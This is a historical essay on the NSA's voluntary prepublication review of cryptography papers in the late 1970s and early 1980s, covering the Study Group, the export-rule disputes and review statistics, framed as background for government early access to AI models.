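# Voluntary government review of cryptography research and its lessons for early access to AI models

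## Why did the NSA want to read cryptography papers before publication?

In the early 1980s, American cryptography researchers could send their papers to the National Security Agency (NSA) before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the researchers were free to refuse. This voluntary prepublication review grew out of a dispute in the late 1970s over who could study codes and who could publish their findings. The case matters again because the US government now asks private developers for early access to their AI models, also under largely voluntary arrangements.

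### Ciphers, keys and public keys

A cipher is a rule for turning a readable message into an unreadable one, and a key is the secret setting of that rule. If the rule is to move every letter forward in the alphabet and the key is 3, CAB becomes FDE, and anyone who knows the key can move the letters back. An outsider has only 25 keys to try, so this cipher is easy to break. Real ciphers have far more keys. A key of *n* binary digits (bits) has 2ⁿ possible values, so doubling its length squares the number of trials a codebreaker may need. For that reason, the code historian David Kahn thought in *Cryptology Goes Public* (1979) that codemakers could always stay ahead of codebreakers, even with computers in use.

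Until the 1970s, both parties to a secret exchange needed the same key, and one of them had to get it to the other safely beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes that step. Each person has two related keys, one for locking messages and one for unlocking them, and can give the first to anyone. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), compared this to a mailbox with two combinations. The owner gives out the combination for putting letters in and keeps the one for taking them out.

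Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT announced their public-key system, RSA, in 1977. In an example with small numbers, the recipient picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with a locking number, 3. To send the message 4, the sender works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of a private number, 7, and divides by 33 again, which leaves a remainder of 4. The private number works because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, and 20 is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). To find the 7, an eavesdropper has to split 33 into its two primes, which is easy. But RSA called for primes of 100 digits or more, according to the NSA's once-secret internal history, Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1998), and nobody knew a practical way to split the product of two such numbers.

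### One agency with two missions

President Truman set up the NSA in 1952 by secret memorandum rather than by statute. Its two jobs were to intercept and read foreign governments' messages and to design the codes that protected the US government's own.

Codebreaking depends on secrecy, because a government that learns its cipher is weak will change it. For that reason, the Allies hid for nearly 30 years after the Second World War that they had read Germany's main ciphers. At a conference of cryptographers from both sides in November 1978, one of the Germans still found it hard to believe. He asked why the Allies had not won the war sooner if they could read everything, and an American historian replied that the codebreaking had in fact helped them win sooner.

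A published paper can do the same damage without mentioning any country. If a mathematician proves that a family of ciphers is weak, every government that uses one can read the proof. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a study for the National Academies, lists this as one of three fears inside the government. Officials also expected foreign states to adopt published ciphers that the NSA would struggle to break, and they thought that open work might expose the principles behind American codes. Such exposure could shorten the life of code equipment, which was built to stay in service for decades. Some machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after World War II, and the NSA was then designing others to last until 2030.

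Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in July 1977, told a House subcommittee in March 1980 that nothing in the public work so far was new to the government, but that his staff worried about what the same bright people might discover in the next ten years. He said he could not give details in public, so outsiders had to take the danger on trust. Decades later, Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in Stanford's magazine, that foreign users had adopted the new ciphers much more slowly than he had expected and that the harm was less dramatic than he had feared.

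The NSA's mission to protect American communications was a reason not to restrict cryptography research too tightly. By the 1970s banks and companies were sending valuable information down lines that anyone with the right equipment could tap. Lloyds Bank asked IBM in 1971 how to secure its cash dispensers. A decade later American banks were moving some $400 billion by computer every day, according to a press figure that Pierce repeated in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984). The Soviet Union was already listening to American telephone calls, which travelled between cities as easily intercepted microwaves. News reports that Kahn cited put the number of intercepted calls at 100,000 a year around Washington alone. Foreign agents might do even more harm if they could alter financial data. The obvious defence was for private organisations to use good ciphers,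 and Wallerstein accepted that too much secrecy about research could itself harm national security.

The two missions conflicted over the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the National Bureau of Standards wanted for unclassified government computers. IBM designed it and the NSA helped to evaluate it. According to Johnson, the NSA's codebreakers feared that a good public standard would spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists, while others in the agency had just learned how much the Soviets were stealing from American telephone lines. The NSA decided to help, then tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56 bits, which allowed about 72 quadrillion possible keys, 1/256 as many as a 64-bit key would have.

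Academic critics suspected worse, including a hidden "trap door" for the NSA. A Senate committee concluded in April 1978 that the agency had not tampered with the design but had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key. The second finding did little to reassure people who already distrusted the agency's role in the standard.

### The quarrel of 1975 to 1978

The first dispute was over who could fund cryptography research. In June 1975, a researcher who worked with the NSA and had a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the agency that pays for much of American basic science, told Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, that only the NSA could lawfully fund such research. Weingarten held up new grants in the field and asked the NSF's lawyers about the claim. Six days later they replied that they could find no such law, and the NSA's own legal office knew of none either. Pierce later wrote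 that the NSA had tried to stop all NSF grants for this research, but the memos collected by the House Committee on Government Operations show only that Weingarten heard the claim from a grantee and that the NSA's lawyers did not support it.

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published "New Directions in Cryptography", the first open account of public-key cryptography. Hellman had an NSF grant. The NSA acknowledged that the two had worked without access to secrets, but it regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs. Hellman said he had earlier asked the agency which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him.

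On April 20, 1977, two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, visited the NSF to discuss its grants. Accounts differ on what the NSF conceded. According to Johnson, John Pasta, who ran the relevant NSF division, thought academic freedom was at stake and refused to give the NSA any control over future grants. Wallerstein, who puts the visit in May, reports that an NSF program officer agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for review, on the condition that the NSF would not accept a negative recommendation without reasons. Pierce concluded that the NSA had in effect gained control of the NSF's funding in the field.

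Letters and memos from the time support the first two accounts together and undercut the third. Weingarten wrote in his file that he had agreed to send the NSA proposals but would not accept reviews like "Don't support this but I can't tell you why." His visitors had first suggested that a presidential directive gave them control of all cryptographic work. When he said the NSF's lawyers had found no directive covering research, they dropped the subject, remarking only that they would have to get a law passed. On May 11 Corry wrote to thank Pasta for being willing to cooperate in considering the "security implications" of grant applications. Five days later Pasta told his superiors that he had agreed only to technical reviews. In November he told Corry the same, and added that applicants could ask for unsigned copies of the NSA's reviews. The NSA could read the proposals but not veto them,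 and its reviewers failed to notice RSA in one of them.

The quarrel became public in the summer of 1977. In July, a member named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He said that cryptography fell under the arms export rules, and that the institute and its authors might face prosecution for publishing or presenting such work without government approval. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters for *Science* found out that he worked for the NSA.

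Hellman took the letter to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, with a memo arguing that weak commercial ciphers were themselves a threat to national security. Schwartz thought publication was lawful but could not rule out a prosecution under the arms export law. Hellman remembered him adding that if Hellman lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you." Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to speak. On Schwartz's advice, and after talking to their families, they stood on the stage on October 10 while Hellman presented their papers, and the government took no action.

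The Senate committee found that Meyer had written his letter on his own initiative, and Inman, who had only just taken over as NSA director, said the same. But Johnson records that officials inside the agency were already discussing using the arms export rules to stop publication, and that Meyer was pushing the idea.

The government then issued two secrecy orders, which legally forbid an inventor to disclose what a patent application contains. One went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had invented a cipher device for protecting computers. The university's patent foundation had applied for a patent in October 1977. The order, which Davida received on April 21, 1978, threatened him with two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed the invention. He first heard of it by telephone, while students in his office listened. The department's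 secretary might already have given a technical report on the work to anyone who asked for it, and the order required Davida to name the people who had it.

Around the same time, the NSA obtained an order against Carl Nicolai and his colleagues in Seattle, who had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios and planned to sell it. Nicolai went to the press and accused the agency of a general plan to limit Americans' privacy.

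The Patent Office lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle order in October. Inman said that a middle-level employee had requested the order on Davida's device, and that the material turned out to be already in print. He said he had made the Seattle decision himself, choosing to "err on the side of national security" after his reviewers disagreed about the scrambler. He also maintained that complaints about academic freedom were unfair in Davida's case, because the NSA would never have sought an order if Davida had simply published in a journal.

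### What the law could reach

Inman was right about that, and it was a problem for the NSA because a secrecy order could keep a patent applicant from disclosing an invention but could not stop an author who only wanted to publish. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office had to issue an order if the head of a defence agency gave the opinion that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security". Each order lasted a year and could be renewed. No court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate. Most orders applied to people who already worked with secrets. In the 1979 fiscal year, the office received 107,409 applications and issued 243 orders, 200 of them for applications that carried classification markings when they arrived.

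Government classification covered even less of the new research. A federal law set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for revealing classified information about codes, but it applied only to information that had already been classified. President Carter's 1978 order on secrecy barred the classification of private research that drew on no classified material, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in the result. Atomic energy was the exception, because a 1954 act made information about it secret from the moment anyone created it. Inman told *Science* in 1978 that the NSA would like similar power over cryptography. The House Committee on Government Operations found "no shred of evidence" that the agency already had such power.

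Grant conditions could bind researchers who took federal money. The NSF encouraged and sometimes required its grantees to publish, and it did not put a secrecy clause in a cryptography grant until December 1980. That clause required Adleman to show the NSF any result that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to 60 days during the review. When the NSF later sought a clause in Rivest's grant, MIT objected and negotiated different wording. Grant conditions did not apply to researchers with private funding or none.

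That left the arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which had the broadest scope on paper. They listed cryptographic devices alongside weapons and required a State Department licence to export the devices or unpublished technical data about them. Telling a foreigner about such data at a symposium in the United States counted as export. The NSA did the technical evaluation of each licence application.

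The rules exempted information that was already published and available to the public, but a footnote made anyone who wanted to publish responsible for getting approval. Read strictly, this meant an author could break the rules by publishing a paper that would be exempt once it appeared. In February 1980, the State Department announced that the footnote did not require anyone to submit work for review before publication. It still required approval before anyone disclosed data covered by the rules to foreign nationals, including in academic talks.

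By then government lawyers had already told the White House that the rules went too far. On May 11, 1978, three weeks after Davida's secrecy order, John Harmon, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sent an opinion to Frank Press, the president's science adviser. It concluded that the rules were "unconstitutional insofar as they establish a prior restraint" on cryptographic ideas and information that private scientists and mathematicians had developed. A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. Harmon's objection did not extend to the licensing of machines. He also thought a requirement to submit cryptographic information before publication might be constitutional if the government drew its guidelines precisely and built in procedural safeguards.

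The opinion had less effect than its wording suggests. As Pierce points out, it was internal advice and did not bind any court. Neither Press nor the Justice Department released it, and the public could read it only after a House subcommittee put it in a hearing record in February 1980. Inman and the chief lawyers of the NSA and the Defense Department thought it was wrong. Inman pointed to a 1978 appeals court decision, *United States v. Edler Industries*, about a company that had exported missile data without a licence. The court upheld the export controls by reading them narrowly, as covering data with a significant relation to particular items on the weapons list. The Justice Department reconsidered its opinion after *Edler* and kept it, distinguishing blueprints for military equipment from cryptographic ideas, on which no court had ruled.

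In January 1979, in the first public speech by an NSA director, Inman said that he knew of no limits on publishing private cryptographic work within the United States, but thought there should be some. A panel of senior NSA officials had given him three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask companies and universities to cooperate voluntarily. Some of the codebreakers preferred to do nothing, because any public argument about ciphers might prompt foreign governments to buy better ones.

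Inman first sought a law. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. Congress and the Carter White House wanted less Pentagon control over trade and research, and the bill made no progress. The agency had no power to stop a paper, so it could only try to persuade the author before publication, after which every foreign government could read it. Inman had already begun talking to the universities, and those talks led in 1980 to the Public Cryptography Study Group, which designed the voluntary review.

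## How did voluntary review work?

Under voluntary review, an author sent a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal, and could publish it whatever the agency said. The NSA had asked for much more, but accepted this arrangement after its own draft law failed and a panel made up mostly of academics rejected a compulsory system.

### From a draft law to a study group

According to Johnson, Inman had two groups study public cryptography in the fall and winter of 1977: the NSA's scientific advisory board and the committee of senior officials that gave him his three options.

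The codebreakers who wanted to do nothing belonged to G Group, a division whose targets included Third World governments. They had a lot to lose. A panel Inman appointed in 1979 found that the group's codebreaking was at an all-time peak, but warned that public cryptography was already producing technology that only specialists had in earlier decades.

Inman first tried legislation. Daniel Silver, the NSA's chief lawyer, circulated a draft of the Cryptologic Information Protection Act, which would have created a U.S. Cryptologic Board. Anyone who defied the board would have faced five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

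The draft conflicted with the president's policy. While NSA officials were recommending tighter control, Carter signed a directive, PD-24, that split responsibility for cryptography between the NSA and the Commerce Department. The NSA continued to protect information about national defence. Commerce was to protect other unclassified information worth guarding, such as data on international currency exchange, and to deal with the private sector. Its telecommunications office, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, soon claimed a say in cryptographic exports and in relations with academics. The NSA fought both claims, and its dispute with Commerce outlasted the Carter administration. Johnson calls Silver's draft "basically dead on arrival" and found no evidence that anyone had seriously considered it.

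Inman had thought from the start that even a successful law would not remove the need to persuade academics. Early in his time as director he went to the University of California at Berkeley, where suspicion of the government went back to the Vietnam War. For an hour, he recalled, it was "a dialogue of the deaf." Then the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues how they would deal with the problem if Inman was telling the truth and national security really was in danger. After that the two sides began to discuss compromises. The faculty wanted an "honest broker" whom both sides could trust.

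Inman took the idea to Richard Atkinson, the head of the NSF. Atkinson suggested the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, and offered NSF money if the council would sponsor the effort.

Inman spoke publicly in January 1979 at the annual meeting of the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association. He called the speech "a significant break with NSA tradition and policy." He came close to confirming that the agency broke foreign ciphers, remarking that it would hardly stay in the business without at least occasional successes. He asked for a dialogue and conceded that the government might have to let most technical information circulate freely and act only in the hardest cases. In a passage Pierce quotes, he also admitted that people could read the arms export rules as requiring government review of scholarly papers published in the United States.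 But he still wanted more authority. He said some people outside the NSA thought the government had too much power over private cryptography, and *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, quotes his reply: "in candor, my concern is that the government has too little."

### The Study Group and the compulsory system it rejected

The nine members of the Public Cryptography Study Group were the NSA's general counsel, by then Daniel Schwartz, and university administrators, mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. Heyman of Berkeley was a co-chairman. Martin Hellman was a member, and so was George Davida, who had been under a secrecy order two years earlier.

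Wallerstein reports that the group neither sought nor obtained security clearances for its work, so its members saw no secret evidence. At first they did not want national security to limit the options they considered. They later accepted the need for some restriction as a working hypothesis, which meant taking the NSA's word for the danger.

This troubled the House committee that had investigated the NSA's dealings with researchers. In December 1980 it complained that the group's public members had "accepted on faith" that interest in cryptography posed threats nobody could name. It also noted that by mid-September the members still had not received copies of the Justice Department's opinion on the arms export rules, which had been public for seven months. They did learn of the opinion before they finished, because Pierce, citing their report, lists it among the things the NSA made known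 to them.

Accounts differ on what the NSA wanted from the group. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the mathematician Susan Landau wrote that the agency argued for a voluntary agreement, with a possible law as a fallback. Pierce describes a more forceful approach. On May 6, 1980, Schwartz sent the members a memo explaining the NSA's view that the arms export rules already allowed the government to restrain publication. At the second meeting, on May 29, the agency said it wanted a uniform system of prepublication review.

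The NSA also outlined two possible laws, one based on review before publication and the other on criminal penalties afterwards. According to Pierce, either law would have made it a crime to publish covered material without a licence from the NSA. Both drafts would have applied to publications "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security," without defining exactly what that covered. Pierce took this from the minutes and the group's own report, so the agency evidently did ask for legal compulsion, even if it was prepared to accept less.

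The group turned down both the draft laws and the use of the arms export rules to control research. Wallerstein gives two reasons for this. The members did not think they had been able to assess the need for secrecy clearly, and they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. Without clearances, the members had no grounds to reject the NSA's warnings outright, but they also had no evidence strong enough to justify making publication a crime.

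On January 5, 1981, the group approved a two-year trial of voluntary review. Every member except Davida supported it. Hellman's vote surprised Johnson, since Hellman had been one of the NSA's most prominent critics. Inman had lobbied Hellman in private, and Johnson writes that Hellman and other academics had come to accept that their work raised a legitimate national security concern.

### One paper's path through the review

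Suppose that in the spring of 1983 a mathematician finds a faster way to split large numbers into their prime factors. The security of RSA encryption depends on that problem being hard.

A researcher first had to find out whether the NSA wanted to see her paper. Under the Study Group's plan, the agency would consult the relevant technical societies, choose the subjects, and invite authors to submit their papers. Johnson describes the area covered as very limited, but nobody could be sure what it included. Landau asked whether the NSA proposed to suppress research on factoring, a basic problem in mathematics as well as the foundation of a cipher.

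The choice of subjects mattered because past voluntary schemes had worked best when they were specific. Pierce recalls that during the Second World War, American newspapers largely complied with a narrow code that named the types of military information to withhold. A voluntary press scheme in the First World War had been largely ineffective because publications that did not take part printed the information. In 1954, the Commerce Department asked businesses not to send unclassified "strategic" data abroad, also with little effect.

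Our mathematician would probably hear of the invitation from a professional society. The American Mathematical Society decided to publicise the NSA's requests without endorsing them. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, encouraged authors to submit their papers to the agency but did not ask whether they had done so. If she ignored the invitation, nothing would happen to her or the journal.

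A researcher who took part sent one copy of her paper to the NSA when she sent another to the journal. The journal's referees started work without waiting for the agency, so the security review need not delay publication, which was a great advantage for her. The NSA disliked this overlap. Wallerstein reports that it feared a "blockbuster" paper, one containing a radical breakthrough, might slip through while both reviews were going on. The agency expected the risk to grow as more people entered the field. At the time, the field had only a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so the agency could realistically promise to read each paper promptly.

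If the NSA objects to one section of the paper, it has to return the manuscript promptly and explain "to the extent feasible" any changes, cuts or delays that it proposes. But the requests with the most at stake could come with the weakest explanations. For example, if the agency is worried because a particular government relies on a cipher that the new method would break, it cannot tell the researcher so without giving away the secret.

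The author can agree to the change, refuse it, or turn to a five-person advisory committee. The director of the NSA appoints two members and the president's science adviser appoints the other three. Landau adds that the members were to hold top security clearances, so they could hear reasons that the author could not. Wallerstein says that an author who disagrees with the NSA asks for this review, while Landau says that the NSA itself would seek it before asking for deletions or trying to prevent publication.

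Either way, the committee can only advise. The NSA can keep asking for the change if the committee sides with the mathematician, and she can still publish the paper in full even if all five members side with the NSA, because neither authors nor publishers have to comply. Since the plan gave nobody the power to forbid anything, Johnson's description of the procedure as a form of "prior restraint" is legally misleading.

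The *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* reprinted the Study Group's report in October 1981, but the NSA did not put its side of the arrangement in writing until April 22, 1982, more than 15 months after the group's vote. On that day its new director, Lincoln Faurer, wrote to the society's executive director, William LeVeque, to explain how the review would operate. Pierce calls this a tentative acceptance and notes that the Study Group's proposal did not bind the agency. The NSA could withdraw as freely as the authors could, and it had not given up its claims under the arms export rules.

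### Davida's dissent

Davida's minority report, *The Case Against Restraints on Non-governmental Research in Cryptography*, appeared alongside the majority's. He opposed any restraint, even a voluntary one. The majority addressed his objections mainly in how it designed the review.

He argued that the NSA's attempt to control publication was legally doubtful, and quoted the Justice Department's opinion on the arms export rules. The majority's plan largely avoided this problem because the department had objected to a compulsory system, and under the plan authors could refuse the NSA's requests. But the plan left the arms export rules in place, so an author who refused a request still had to consider them before presenting the work to foreign colleagues.

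Davida also doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working cipher systems. Cipher Deavours, an associate editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, had raised a similar concern in June 1980, when he wrote to Heyman that so many kinds of cipher were in use that the government could declare almost any idea critical. He cited a paper by the American codebreaker William Friedman, which he said the NSA had classified after it had circulated freely around the world for 30 years.

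The majority responded by having the NSA consult the technical societies about which subjects to cover. This gave researchers a say, but the NSA still made the final choice, and Davida and Deavours distrusted its judgement on that question.

Davida also objected that withholding results would damage the direction and quality of research. The majority could answer that, under its plan, authors would not have to wait for the NSA before approaching a journal, the agency would respond quickly, and authors could refuse its requests. A group of mathematicians and computer scientists who advised the NSF still sided with Davida. In July 1981 they called the review "unnecessary, unprecedented," and likely to harm American scientists' ability and willingness to stay at the forefront of the field. They added that cryptography was no more dangerous than many other areas of basic research, and that it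 stood out only because one government agency had controlled it for nearly 30 years.

The Commerce Department received similar advice. In June 1981, in *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, Walling, Parker and Wood (1981) predicted that existing restrictions would discourage researchers from exploring ideas related to cryptography and would reduce American companies' technical lead. They had interviewed more than 60 experts in the United States and Europe. They mainly recommended that the government weigh the civilian value of cryptography against the Defense Department's concerns, and they advised against using the arms export rules to limit scientific talks or papers. The experts generally agreed that civilian cryptography needed support but disagreed sharply about what controls should look like and how far civilians would act voluntarily.

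These were forecasts made when the trial had hardly begun. The Commerce study also came from the side of the government that was competing with the NSA for control of the subject. Walling and colleagues acknowledged that, because their project was unclassified, it concentrated on the benefits of civilian cryptography and did not measure the threat to intelligence.

The same limit affected Davida's broadest argument, that the benefits of open research to the public far outweighed the risks to the NSA. Davida wrote that the NSA should "perform its mission in the old-fashioned way ..." He and others thought that the lack of good commercial ciphers endangered the country more than anything foreign governments might learn from journals. Landau mentions the grain sales of 1972 and 1973, when the Soviet Union was able to buy record amounts after listening to the Department of Agriculture's telephone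 calls.

The majority had no good answer to this, because it had accepted the need for some restriction as a hypothesis and had no secret evidence to test it with. Davida could not prove his case either. Nobody outside the government could say how many foreign ciphers the NSA was reading, or how many of those a published paper might stop it from reading.

His remaining worry was that a voluntary system might be the first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the Study Group's report as proof that even academics saw a need for controls. The majority had limited the plan to a trial, which gave some protection, but the agency could still use the trial to argue for a law. Pierce, relying on James Bamford's 1982 book about the NSA, *The Puzzle Palace*, wrote that the agency had already threatened to enforce restrictive laws because so many researchers were not cooperating.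 The NSA worried about the opposite precedent. It told Wallerstein's panel at the National Academies that it was uneasy about what the voluntary arrangement might mean for the future.

### The stricter route through grants

While the Study Group was still meeting, the NSA was also trying to influence research through government grants. The NSF sent the NSA cryptography proposals for comment. In July and August 1980, Inman wrote to the NSF about two of them, one from Leonard Adleman and one from Ronald Rivest, both co-inventors of RSA. The NSA had concluded that openly publishing their probable results would seriously harm national security. Inman proposed that the two researchers contact the NSA about funding.

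According to Landau, Adleman was renewing a grant and had already renegotiated his budget when he heard that, for "national security reasons," the NSF could not pay for part of the work. The foundation would support his research on the difficulty of problems about numbers and on chip design, but not his cryptography. Soon afterwards Inman telephoned him and offered NSA money. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page on August 27.

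It was normal for one agency to take over a proposal from another. The NSF had limited funds and usually stepped aside when a government department with a practical interest in some research wanted to pay for it. The worry in this case was secrecy, and Landau asked whether the NSA might classify research it had paid for.

President Carter's 1978 order on secrecy had taken away the NSF's power to classify information. If an employee or contractor of an agency without that power produced something that seemed to need classifying, the order required the agency to send it to one that could classify it, which then had 30 days to decide. As of September 1980, the office that supervised the order had not handled any such case, and it was far from clear that a professor with a research grant counted as a contractor.

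On November 6, 1980, the NSF's acting director, Donald Langenberg, explained its policy in a letter to *Science* and *Nature*. The foundation would keep supporting cryptography, coordinate its grants with the NSA, and encourage the NSA to start its own grant programme. It would also make sure its reporting requirements allowed it to meet its duties under the secrecy order.

Adleman's award followed on December 9, with the secrecy clause attached. The NSF said it did not expect the results of basic research to be classified "except in very rare instances." Adleman had to notify the foundation immediately of anything that might require classification. He could not publish such results or circulate them privately during the review, which could last up to 60 days. He also agreed to help secure all related notes and papers if the government classified a result.

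These terms were much stricter than the Study Group's plan. If our imagined mathematician had held a grant like Adleman's, and it had seemed that her factoring method might be classified, she would have had to wait up to two months before sending it to a journal, instead of sending it to the journal and the NSA on the same day. The government could then have classified the work rather than just asking her to change it, and she would have had no committee of five to consult.

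Adleman's grant required him to report only results that might need classifying, so he made the first judgement himself. A researcher could also avoid the conditions by not taking the money. Pierce cites a June 1981 report in the newsletter of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics about a cryptographer who turned down an NSF grant because he feared the NSA would control his funding and research.

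The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, refused to accept the same wording. It said the clause was unnecessary and conflicted with its policy on cryptographic research. MIT already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for technical comment.

This practice let the NSA see every paper early, often before it was final, but the agency never had exclusive access to a result. By the time an NSA reader had an objection, the author's colleagues elsewhere might have had the same draft for just as long, and the author could not have recalled every copy. MIT offered the NSA notice of its research without any period of secrecy in which to act on it.

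The NSF and MIT agreed on different wording, and Rivest received his grant on September 25, 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter. The NSA meanwhile set up its own programme of unclassified research grants, as Atkinson had suggested to it in 1978, and made the first award in the 1982 fiscal year. Hellman was one of the first applicants. The NSF's advisers feared that the NSF's tight budget would soon leave the NSA dominating the field, and recommended that the Commerce Department pay for some of the research.

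On April 2, 1982, less than three weeks before Faurer wrote to the mathematicians, President Reagan signed a new order on secrecy that settled the question of who counted as a contractor by explicitly naming grantees. Anyone with a grant from an agency that could not classify information now had to protect results they themselves believed required classification. Wallerstein read this as leaving the initial judgement to the researcher. A cryptographer with a federal grant therefore had to decide whether a new result might be secret, usually without a clearance and without knowing which ciphers the NSA was trying to break or protect.

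## What did the review catch, and who gained or lost?

By 1984 the NSA had challenged nine of the roughly 200 papers that researchers had sent it. The researchers changed six of the nine and withdrew the other three. Nobody outside the agency knows whether this protected any secrets. Researchers kept their right to publish and gained a new source of grants. The agency got an early look at their work but no power to stop publication.

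### The surviving counts

Four counts survive from the 1980s. Wallerstein published one in 1982, and Landau gave another about two years after the Study Group's recommendations. The Office of Technology Assessment, which studied technical questions for Congress, printed figures for 1984 in *Major Trends in Policy Development* (1987). It took the number of papers from *Science* and the number of challenges from the NSA. Most recently, NSA spokeswoman Cynthia Beck told the *New York Times* that the agency approved about 93 percent of submissions (Markoff, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, 1989).

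| Source | Papers sent to the NSA | Papers it objected to | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallerstein, 1982 | about 46 | 2, both settled by agreement | 4% | 0.5–15% |
| Landau, about 1983 | 35 | 2, with "minor changes" suggested | 6% | 0.7–19% |
| Office of Technology Assessment, for 1984 | about 200 | 9 (6 modified, 3 withdrawn) | 4.5% | 2–8% |
| Markoff, 1989 | not given | not given | about 7% | unknown |

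The last column gives the range of underlying objection rates that would fit each count reasonably well. The ranges are wide because the counts are small. If the NSA had objected to one more of the 46 papers, its rate would have risen from 4.3 to 6.5 percent. In 1989 the NSA did not approve 7 percent of papers, which is inside all three ranges, so there is no clear sign that it became stricter. The rate also held steady between 1982 and 1984, when about 154 more papers came in and the NSA objected to seven, or 4.5 percent.

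The sources may have counted slightly different things. Wallerstein counted papers that the NSA thought had implications for national security, while Beck counted papers that the NSA approved, over an unspecified period. Landau's total is lower than Wallerstein's although she seems to have written later, so she may have used an older figure. Both report two problem papers, probably the same two.

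Most of these numbers probably came from the NSA. But Wallerstein drew on briefings from both sides, by Martin Hellman and Ronald Rivest as well as Howard Rosenblum, a senior NSA official. This lends some support to his statement that everyone involved was satisfied with how the two cases ended.

The NSA saw a substantial share of the field's papers. Wallerstein put the field's total output at fewer than 100 papers a year. At that rate, the 46 papers sent to the NSA in 1981 and 1982 were at least 23 percent of those written. The next 154 arrived in about two years, which is close to the field's entire output at Wallerstein's rate, so either most authors were taking part by then or the field had grown. Pierce nevertheless declared in 1984 that the voluntary system had failed.

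Authors were free to refuse the NSA's requests, but according to the agency's figures for 1984, none of the nine who received one did. This suggests that the requests had considerable influence, although nine cases are too few to show that refusals were rare. Even if each author had a one in four chance of refusing, there would be about an 8 percent chance that all nine would comply. The agency's records may also have been incomplete. In 1989, Xerox executives said the NSA had reviewed a paper by their employee Ralph Merkle and asked them not to publish it, but Beck said the agency had no record of a review.

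### Why the counts do not measure harm prevented

Authors chose what to send, so the papers the NSA read were not a fair sample of the field. Suppose researchers write 100 papers, ten of which would damage the agency's codebreaking. The NSA receives 45 of the 90 harmless papers but only two of the damaging ones. It objects to those two and misses the other eight. Now suppose only two of the 100 papers are damaging, and the NSA receives both along with 44 harmless ones. It objects to both and misses nothing. The objection rate is about 4 percent in both cases, so the rate alone can't show how many damaging papers the review missed.

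An objection from the NSA did not prove that a paper was dangerous. The agency kept its reasons secret, so outsiders could not check them. It had also made mistakes before; for example, it obtained a secrecy order on work that Davida had already published.

Even when the agency was right, its request might come too late, because authors had often discussed their work with colleagues before sending in their papers. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that a law against publishing would not have kept results secret, because researchers would "give 100 talks" before they submitted a paper.

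Someone else might also make the same discovery. Landau pointed out that American restrictions could not stop researchers in other countries from working on the same questions. RSA illustrates why secrecy at home might achieve little. According to Johnson, government cryptologists had discovered the technique five years before Rivest and his two colleagues, and still regarded it as secret when the three found it independently.

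To estimate how much harm the review prevented, someone would have to know which foreign ciphers the nine challenged papers threatened, whether the governments using those ciphers would have read the papers and changed their ciphers, and how soon the same results would have appeared elsewhere. The NSA could perhaps have answered the first question, but even the agency would have found the other two hard.

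### The "blockbuster" and the missed RSA proposal

According to Wallerstein, the NSA worried most that a single "blockbuster" breakthrough might slip through the review. A few years without a blockbuster could not rule out a risk that the NSA would have found intolerable. If 1.5 percent of all papers were blockbusters, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of finding none in the first 200. In a field producing 100 papers a year, a rate of 1.5 percent would mean three blockbusters every two years.

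The NSA could miss such a paper because of the simultaneous journal review, because an author never sent it in, or because the agency's readers didn't understand its importance. They had already failed to see the importance of RSA when they read a grant proposal.

Some years before the voluntary review began, the NSA read the application for the NSF grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. Johnson writes that the application was worded so generally that the agency "did not spot the threat" and returned it without comment. The NSA missed the threat despite its expertise. Wallerstein thought the agency's technical competence was one of the things that distinguished cryptography from other sciences, where the government would find it much harder to judge a paper's effect on national security.

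The NSA had little chance of containing RSA once its three inventors had announced it. *Scientific American* described the system in August 1977, and the inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. Corrigan-Gibbs, citing Steven Levy's book *Crypto*, reports that they received 7,000 requests. According to Landau, Rivest stopped sending copies on the advice of MIT's lawyers after Joseph Meyer's letter about the arms export rules, but the three later decided to resume.

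Inman responded by trying to see more proposals. The Office of Naval Research had helped pay for the RSA work, so he visited its director, who promised that the office would coordinate all such grants with the NSA. Corrigan-Gibbs infers from the NSA's internal history that the agency would have tried to derail Rivest's application if its reviewers had understood where the research would lead.

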